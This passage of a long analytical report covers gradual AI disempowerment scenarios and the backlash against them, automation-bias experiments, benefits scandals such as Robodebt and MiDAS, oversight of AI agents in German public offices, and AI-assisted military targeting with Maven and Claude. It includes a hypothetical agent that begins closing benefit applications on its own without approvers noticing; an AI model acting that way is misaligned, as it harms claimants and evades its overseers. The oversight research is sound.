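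The criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots, but only after the collapse has begun. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but expect automated security forces to contain it. Still, neither scenario includes opposition that succeeds early enough to change the course of events.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could produce such opposition. One is interpretation, in which people react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if the real cause was bad management.

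Such beliefs have political effects once people organise around them. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. A recent example is the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI during its 2023 strike. Jedlička notes that workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects countermobilisation, in which people whose jobs depend on AI companies could become a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend the technology against "anti-AI radicals".

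These cases show that people resist, but not that resistance works. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Institutions also affect how AI spreads. The European Union's labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what people may say about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world. Early decisions can also shape a technology for a long time, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 ended a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Such lock-in could help correction by preserving an early safeguard, but it could also keep a bad scoring tool in place after the public has turned against it.

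The remaining mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People who grow up with AI companions may want to protect them. Others may fight to regain freedom they feel AI restricts, a response psychologists call reactance.

### The "social singularity"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI becomes so powerful, perhaps by improving itself, that it transforms society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a rupture that people cause because they expect such a point, whether or not AI ever reaches it. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation would not qualify.

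Suppose millions of office workers become convinced that AI will replace them within five years. They elect a government that bans automated decisions in public services and taxes computing so heavily that companies cancel their largest projects. The workers' prediction would then have helped to prevent the job losses they expected. But expectation could also speed AI up, if a government thought the threshold was near and spent heavily to reach it before its rivals.

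Jedlička predicts disruption, possibly violent, rather than a calm return to balance. A revolt might bring down the companies and politicians who back AI, but if the authorities crushed it, the existing order might be strengthened for decades. Society could also drift for years, much as the gradual scenarios describe, until unrest broke out with little warning. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but this does not guarantee that they would escape one involving AI more intelligent than people.

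He leaves the question of when each mechanism would be decisive to later research. His critique gives good reasons to doubt that any smooth path, including one to catastrophe, is the most likely, but it does not show that disrupted paths end better.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also reject technological determinism, but they expect a more orderly adjustment. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades.

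Their argument depends on the delay between an invention and its effects. A new AI method changes little until a company turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time, however quickly the methods improve. Electricity brought few visible productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, reorganise production and train workers differently.

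Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was useless for warning doctors who had not yet noticed the problem.

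Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these applications relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They see this as evidence that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work. It is less reassuring about embedding, because the applications had still become common, and even a spreadsheet can become embedded.

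If change is slow, institutions have time to react. After automated trading contributed to the 2010 flash crash, for instance, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience over trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They want governments to protect the free press, hire more technical experts and require organisations to report incidents, among other measures. Replying directly to Kasirzadeh, they write that accumulating harms such as inequality and the loss of social trust are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

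The argument that societies will correct harms in time is strongest for public offices, but only where people can trace a bad decision to the software. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, though they agree it is a concern. They also admit that social media is a bad precedent. When a car or plane crashes, people can usually tell that the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

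Later essays add qualifications. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the development that worries Burnham. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) concedes that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Resilience requires legislators and many agencies to work together, which Kapoor and Narayanan think the US federal government does badly. This is a serious admission because slow change protects people only if institutions use the extra time.

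In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that slowing change can buy time, but oppose making the status quo a goal in itself, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They would therefore probably see some of the resistance that Jedlička expects as a mistake.

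### How a response changes the capacity example

The imaginary agency from the discussion of polycrisis shows how much the speed and strength of a response matter. It loses 7 points of capacity a year and regains 4, so it falls from 100 to its failure point of 40 in 20 years.

Now suppose the damage provokes a reaction. For every 10 points the agency has lost, voters and legislators add 1 point to its yearly recovery. At a capacity of 90 it regains 5 points a year, and at 80 it regains 6. At 70 it regains 7, which equals the yearly loss, so the decline stops there. If C is capacity, the balance is:

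4 + (100 − C) / 10 = 7, so C = 70

That is well above 40, but the reaction has not repaired the earlier damage. If capacity rose above 70, people would have less to complain about, so the extra recovery would shrink and capacity would fall back.

Real reactions also take time, because people have to notice the harm, agree on its cause, pass a law and train staff. One could represent this delay by making each year's extra recovery depend on how much capacity the agency had lost 10 or 15 years earlier. AI could also weaken the reaction, for instance if disinformation left people unsure whom to blame. In the table's last row, society adds only 1 point of recovery for every 25 lost.

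| Extra yearly recovery | Delay | What happens to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Fails in year 20 |
| 1 point for every 10 lost | None | Capacity settles at 70 |
| 1 point for every 10 lost | 10 years | Capacity falls to 53.5, then starts to recover |
| 1 point for every 10 lost | 15 years | Fails in year 23 |
| 1 point for every 25 lost | None | Fails in year 40 |

The agency can survive a delay of 10 years here, but a response delayed by 15 years extends its life by only three years. The weak response doubles the agency's life and slows its decline to less than 1 point a year towards the end, so officials might easily conclude, wrongly, that they had nearly solved the problem.

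The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the harm that the conflicts Jedlička expects would do. A long strike by caseworkers might force a ministry to change its software, but it would also reduce the agency's capacity while it lasted.

### The votes on data centres

In the US elections of 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They sided against the data centres in 40 of the 41, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

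Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres. Some of the measures were only advisory.

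These places are not representative of the whole country, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a data centre. But there was opposition elsewhere too. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

The issue had also entered state politics. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the incoming senator, James Talarico, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which one research group expects to cost almost $3.3 billion. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had urged her predecessor to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects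 the results to a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

This is mobilisation of the kind Jedlička describes, but it falls short of a social singularity. Companies can still build elsewhere, and most of the voters' complaints were about present problems rather than a future in which AI surpasses people. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, noise, land use and pressure on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure.

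Software inside a public office is much harder to organise against than a data centre. People know where a data centre will stand, they can blame it for higher electricity bills, and the town can often vote before construction starts. When a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, its letter to the claimant may not mention that software scored the claim. Other claimants with the same problem are scattered across the region and cannot easily find one another. The office also signs the contract with its supplier without a public vote. Even if a town banned data centres, its welfare office could keep using a scoring tool that runs on computers in another state.

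Narayanan and Kapoor's comparisons with nuclear power and social media support the same conclusion. Nuclear power provoked a strong backlash in many countries because its safety risks were local, and this is generally thought to have severely held back the industry. Social media's harms were harder to trace, and governments responded slowly. Data centres are more like nuclear power stations because their effects are local, while scoring tools are more like social media because their harms are harder to trace.

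The votes could still affect embedded software indirectly. The campaigns have trained organisers and shown politicians that opposing the AI industry can be popular, and both groups could turn to welfare software next. Fewer data centres might also make computing more expensive, although this would hardly affect a simple scoring tool. But the votes are weak evidence that people will notice a harm they cannot see. Better evidence would come from cases where claimants or journalists uncovered a faulty system and forced an agency to stop using it.

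### Why correction might still fail

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because pressure in one part of society can prevent correction in another, as in the hypothetical country whose parliament relied on revenue from the companies it was supposed to tax.

People might also fail to notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which most people remain well off, perhaps through government payments, while their share of economic power shrinks. The reaction in the capacity example depends on people seeing how much the agency has lost, but they would not see their shrinking share in the usual statistics, where growth would look healthy.

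Jedlička stresses that people who expect powerful AI may act to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that these people may also prepare for it in ways that bring it closer. If students expect software to decide benefit claims, fewer will train as caseworkers, which makes it even harder for the benefits office to stop relying on the software.

The ballot results count against any claim that wealthy companies already control local politics. But the people who voted still work, pay taxes and buy electricity, so governments and businesses have practical reasons to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a later period, when AI has weakened those reasons. If they are right, a delayed response will also be weaker, because the public will have less power in year 15 than it had in year 5.

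## Does human review catch errors in public administration?

Public offices often defend their software by saying that an official makes the final decision. This protects people only if the official sometimes overrules the software, and does so mostly when it is wrong. Supporters of stronger human control think that training, time and authority can enable officials to do this. Researchers who want to change institutions reply that the official usually sees a case after others have made the choices that matter. Experiments can settle part of this dispute, and three benefits scandals are a harder test.

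### Experiments with automated advice

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, some with only gauges and some with a computer that also monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they knew the gauges were always right.

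Researchers call these errors of omission (missing what the machine missed) and errors of commission (following the machine's wrong advice). In a benefits office, a caseworker may overlook a mistake because the software did not flag it, or refuse a valid claim because the software recommended refusal. But students in a simulator have no professional training and nobody's income depends on their decisions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often caseworkers make these errors.

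Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied pretrial release decisions, in which US judges often see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Green and Chen built a similar score from the records of 47,141 defendants and recruited 554 people online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk for each. A randomly chosen group also saw the score. All the defendants had been released, so Green and Chen could check every prediction against what happened.

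One of their measures was the false positive rate, the share of harmless defendants wrongly judged likely to cause trouble. It was 17.7 per cent for people without the score, 14.8 per cent for people with it, and 10.1 per cent for the score alone. So the score improved people's judgement, but they still did worse than the score alone. A tool like this one would help an office that had relied on caseworkers alone, but adding caseworkers to a fully automated process would reduce accuracy.

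The participants were also poor judges of when to trust the score. Their opinion of its accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence on predictions about each defendant with a simple formula:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate of people who did not see the score, t is the average estimate of those who did, and r is the score. If people without the score put the risk at 30 per cent, the score is 50 per cent, and people who see it say 42 per cent, the influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. The measured average influence was 0.61. But when the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, so people may use a score in a way that treats two groups differently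 even if the score itself is unbiased between them.

The participants were not judges, and they saw only the five facts behind the score plus the defendant's race and gender. A judge who questions a defendant, or a caseworker who telephones a claimant, may learn something the model lacks. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested several ways of presenting the advice in a follow-up experiment on pretrial release and lending. Some improved people's predictions, but none led people to rely on the score more when it was accurate than when it was inaccurate.

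### Officials who ignore the advice or agree selectively

Real judges have often followed risk scores less closely than the students in the simulator did. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its courts to use a risk score. According to an evaluation that Green and Chen cite, the score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants. The rate at which judges granted such releases rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back towards its old level. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge a risk score in randomly selected cases, and early results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

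Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments. Participants evaluated teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. In the second, however, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

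They then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently dominated the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, their alertness might fade as they forget it.

Other research on front-line staff suggests that officials do not simply obey algorithmic tools. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public officials about how they used these tools. They most often combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. Interviews can show how officials see their own work, but officials may not notice, or admit, that they defer.

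*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that Dutch police officers mainly trusted AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This would help them catch errors when the software is wrong and they are right. But when a recommendation reflects a prejudice the officer shares, the officer will approve it and feel more certain about it.

### A case in which reviewers caught the errors

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county uses a machine-learning score to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and the fault caused the system to show some staff the wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

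Unlike Green and Chen's participants, these workers were experienced, had heard what the caller said and could consult the family's records. This gave them their own reasons to doubt a score that looked too low or too high. The study also cites research in which people relied on automation less when they had to account for their decisions, and more when tasks were complex and time was short. The county's result may not apply to a caseworker who has 20 minutes and only the software's summary.

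A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better when people were initially more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Gaube and colleagues, who cite this review, reserve "synergy" for cases in which people and AI together outperform either alone, and treat it as the most demanding standard for oversight. Less demanding standards are that people catch some errors, or that they can take over when the system fails.

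### Does knowledge of AI make people better reviewers?

If inexperience causes automation bias, training should reduce it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

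People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

However, changing an answer can be reasonable. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI most, but is weaker evidence of who relies on it too much.

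Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimate from a statistical model that, when the advice was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the comparison group would follow it.

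This is encouraging for training caseworkers, but the study cannot separate the effect of training from that of West Point's selection of students. The cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft during practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the comparison group. The model adjusts for this gap, but not for every difference between future officers and other young people.

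Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure probably overstates how much good advice reviewers waste. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, there should have been about 519 rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that answer would be counted as rejecting the advice.

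Neither aircraft experiment used a real AI system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people checking answers from a language model they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". None of the methods it tested had an overall advantage, but showing people arguments for both possible answers helped them when the model was wrong. When people researched a question online, they became more confident in the model's answer even if it was incorrect. Giving reviewers more time to investigate may therefore achieve little if they start from the machine's answer and look for support.

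Most of these experiments also lasted only minutes, whereas a caseworker may see thousands of recommendations over several years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that account for this repeated exposure. Without such experiments, researchers can say little about whether careful reviewers stay careful after a year of nearly always correct recommendations.

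### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers can add errors as well as correct them, because they sometimes overturn correct decisions. Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 300. They also wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285. The office ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than without review.

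Reviewers in this example are far better at recognising bad decisions than a person choosing at random. They overturn 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and only 3 per cent of the right ones. The total rises because there are 19 times as many right decisions to spoil. In general, review reduces the number of errors if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and w is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. With the other numbers unchanged, review would start to help if reviewers caught more than 57 per cent of the errors, if they overturned fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions, or if the system got more than about 7 per cent of cases wrong.

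| Situation | Errors without review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 500 | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| Reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors | 500 | 200 | 285 | 485 |
| Reviewers overturn 2 per cent of correct decisions | 500 | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| The system makes twice as many errors | 1,000 | 600 | 270 | 870 |
| The system makes fewer errors | 200 | 120 | 294 | 414 |
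| Reviewers see only 2,000 doubtful cases, with 300 of the errors | 500 | 380 | 51 | 431 |

Reviewers who reduce errors with one version of the software can add errors when the software improves. If the system makes 200 errors instead of 500, reviewers who behave as before would more than double the errors by overturning correct decisions. In practice they would probably overturn fewer decisions, but they might then catch fewer errors too. An office that tested its reviewers with last year's version of an adaptive system would have to test them again.

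Of the four rows that start with 500 errors, the last ends with the fewest, because reviewers spend their time where errors are common. This works only if the office can recognise doubtful cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public services check their AI, argues that oversight depends both on which outputs reach reviewers and on how competent the reviewers are. Its experiment covered one model and one task and did not observe any reviewers, so it cannot show how much decisions would improve with better selection. Selection can also hide errors. If 200 of the mistakes are in cases to which the system assigns high confidence, no reviewer will see them.

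A simple count also treats all errors as equal. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are all refusals. Review then reduces the number of people who wrongly lose their benefit from 500 to 300, and the 285 new errors are payments to people who did not qualify. Many governments would reasonably accept that exchange, since someone wrongly refused a benefit can lose their home, while the state can bear an overpayment more easily. If reviewers instead looked for fraud among approved claims, the new errors would deny benefits to people who were entitled to them.

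British officials have relied on human review without showing that it works. The Department for Work and Pensions uses software to select claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for fraud checks. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that an internal analysis had found that the software wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. The department had earlier said that the system raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person makes the final decision. Even if that decision is fair, some groups still face more investigations and longer waits.

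### Three benefits scandals

The following three cases did far more harm than any experiment. In each, public offices accused large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud.

| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits scandal (Netherlands) | MiDAS (Michigan, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents officially recognised as victims | About 40,000 |
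| How long it ran | 2015 to November 2019 | About 2005 to 2019 | October 2013 to about August 2015 |
| Who raised the alarm | Benefit recipients, campaigners, staff, a tribunal member and journalists | A lawyer for the parents, the national ombudsman, officials, journalists and two members of parliament | Claimants, a university law clinic and other lawyers |
| What stopped it | A court case that the government conceded | Pressure from parliament and the press, and a change of course by the highest administrative court | A federal lawsuit and public criticism |

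The scheme popularly known as Robodebt compared people's benefit records with their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office recorded only annual income. If someone did not supply payslips to explain a difference, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would therefore record A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits and issue a demand for repayment, even though the person had reported everything correctly.

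Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 such differences a year and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, the government sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove they didn't owe the money. The scheme therefore mostly removed human review of individual debts, and its history supports the case for keeping that review. In total, the government claimed more than A$1.7 billion that it had no legal right to, and collected about A$750 million of this.

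But people higher up could have stopped the scheme and did not. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful without new legislation. Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on the debts, told her superiors that the scheme was treating people unjustly. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government accepted the ruling for that one person but left all the other debts in place. It did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The scheme continued for more than two years, until Victoria Legal Aid brought a case for Deanna Amato and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

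In the Dutch scandal, officials did review cases. From 2013, the tax authority, which paid childcare benefits, used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff were not told why the model had given someone a high score. They therefore could not check the reasons for the score. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully scored applicants partly on whether they were Dutch citizens.

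The risk model caused only part of the damage. Anti-fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The authority also read the law so strictly that a family could have to repay a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Courts upheld this reading for years, so officials who applied it were following the rules, and even a reviewer who found no fraud might still have demanded the money. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the strict reading in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

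MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, allows the most direct comparison between decisions made with and without human involvement. It checked for differences between the reports of unemployed people and their former employers. Like Robodebt, it could spread someone's earnings over weeks in which they had not worked. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated a failure to answer within about ten days as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

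Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings from this period. Of the 40,195 findings the system made alone, 85 per cent were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the 22,589 findings in which a person took some part. The difference suggests that people prevented many false accusations, though it does not measure the effect of human review exactly, because the two groups may have contained different types of case. An office can still conclude little from the fact that a person took part, since almost half of the findings involving staff were wrong.

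### What carries over to adaptive AI

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules and were not adaptive AI. A clerk could have made the same mistakes by hand, only more slowly. The Dutch risk model was closer to today's systems because it learned from earlier cases, but much of the harm in the Netherlands came from the law and from fraud investigators. These scandals therefore cannot show how often modern AI makes mistakes or whether caseworkers would notice them.

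These cases provide better evidence about how public offices behave. In each country, the office acted on accusations faster than people could contest them, and required claimants to prove that the computer was wrong. Complaints reached officials long before the practice ended. The rule usually changed only after a court, a parliament or the press intervened, because caseworkers had no power to change it. An adaptive system would leave all of these pressures in place.

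Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls the general problem an "oversight fallacy", in which governments check a system's results but neglect the earlier decisions about its goals, data and acceptable trade-offs. He recommends that elected officials and agencies make those decisions before a system is used, and that contracts set conditions under which it must pause or undergo review. The Robodebt record supports his diagnosis, since a lawful method of calculating income would have protected more people than extra reviewers could have. It gives less support to his remedy, because the government went ahead despite receiving legal advice beforehand.

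Adaptive AI might make errors harder to correct in court. Robodebt's opponents could explain its mistake in a few sentences, and a single ruling against averaging undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. A system that weighs hundreds of facts and changes with each update may have no single rule for a court to strike down, and the office may be using another version by the time a case is heard. Caputo's proposed dossiers and notices of model changes would address this, but no court yet requires them.

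Researchers can also run modern software on thousands of test cases and look for patterns that no individual reviewer would see. Running Robodebt's averaging method on a few hundred people with irregular work would have exposed its mistake within days. Anyone with access to the software and a reason to look could run such a test, without an adaptive system or an exceptional caseworker.

### Overseeing AI agents in German public offices

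Public bodies are considering using AI agents, for example to collect documents, query a database and write to an applicant. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether existing oversight could cope with these agents. They interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

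The officials said that separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility reviewed a project when it began, when it used new types of data or when it entered a new stage. Some of these units could veto a project. The units generally did not monitor a system after approving it. Only one official mentioned a body with formal authority specifically over AI.

Periodic approval may be adequate for a fixed form or database. But an agent can take many actions between approvals, and an update may change its behavior. If the benefits office approved an agent in January, and by June it had begun to close applications whenever a doctor's letter was late, the approval units would have no reason to check. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want oversight to continue during use and to involve the departments that work with the agent, with some central coordination.

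The same interviews suggest why this will be difficult. Officials said that staff outside the digital units often lacked technical skills and were already very busy, so checking imperfect software felt like an extra burden. Relations between project teams and approval units were often hostile. Some teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the units, which could prevent risky projects or merely teach people what not to mention. Officials who had worked in teams that included oversight specialists from the start reported better results.

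Six interviewees are too few to represent a country's public administration, let alone those of other countries. All six had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues. The interviews also dealt with the oversight of existing digital projects, and the conclusions about agents are the researchers' inference. Schmitz and colleagues nevertheless point out that the departments best placed to notice an agent's mistakes have the least time to look for them, a practical problem that better training alone would not solve.

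## Does AI advice change military decisions that humans formally make?

Military staffs are short of time too, and a commander who approves the wrong target cannot undo the strike. Armies that use AI to find targets generally describe it as advice and leave the approval to a person. How much that person really decides depends on what the software shows, what it leaves out and how many other decisions are waiting. Armies publish little about this, and the fullest public record concerns the US military's Maven Smart System and its use against Iran in 2026.

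### From sensor data to approval

A targeting support system gathers satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence files. Software looks for objects of interest, matches them with the files and shows them on a shared map. It may then rank the possible targets and suggest which unit could attack each one. Intelligence officers and lawyers check the proposals before a commander approves or rejects them.

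In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Bode (2025) notes that AI software that supports military decisions may organise existing data, predict what could happen or recommend a course of action. All three uses affect what reaches the commander.

| Stage | What the software does | What the commander may not see |
|---|---|---|
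| Collection | Combines sensor data with intelligence files | Files that are years out of date |
| Detection | Marks objects that resemble known targets | Objects that the software missed or discarded |
| Ranking | Orders possible targets by a score | How the score weighs one factor against another |
| Recommendation | Matches targets with units | Alternatives to attacking, such as waiting |
| Approval | Presents the case for each target | How carefully anyone checked the earlier stages |

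Suppose a system scores each site by multiplying its military value, from 0 to 10, by the probability that the site is what the files describe. A warehouse with a value of 6 and a probability of 0.9 scores 5.4. A command post with a value of 10 and a probability of 0.5 scores 5.0, so the warehouse ranks higher.

But the latest photograph of the warehouse is two years old, and that of the command post is new. If the designers had reduced the probability by 20 per cent for each year since the last photograph, the warehouse would have scored 6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 3.5, and the command post would have come first. A commander who sees only the ranking cannot tell that it depends on how the designers treated old photographs.

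### How Maven grew

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies, now combines many kinds of data and speeds up much of the targeting process. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that the system had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February.

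Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Marine Corps is widening access under a licence that took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO has acquired a version too (Chatham House, 2026, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*).

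In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year, which gives it a more secure place in the budget. The Pentagon had already raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. Mazol said commands want to sign up as soon as they "see the power of it". This suggests a reinforcing loop in which use in war creates demand, and each new user makes the system more central to military work. Retiring the older systems avoids duplicated effort, but it may also remove a second source that officers could have compared with Maven.

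The Pentagon wants even more speed. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes a tool built on AI agents and says concerns persist about how to govern such agents.

### Speed in Operation Epic Fury

US Central Command, which is responsible for operations in the Middle East, used Maven together with Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the two systems generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

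Claude's contribution is less clear. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets.

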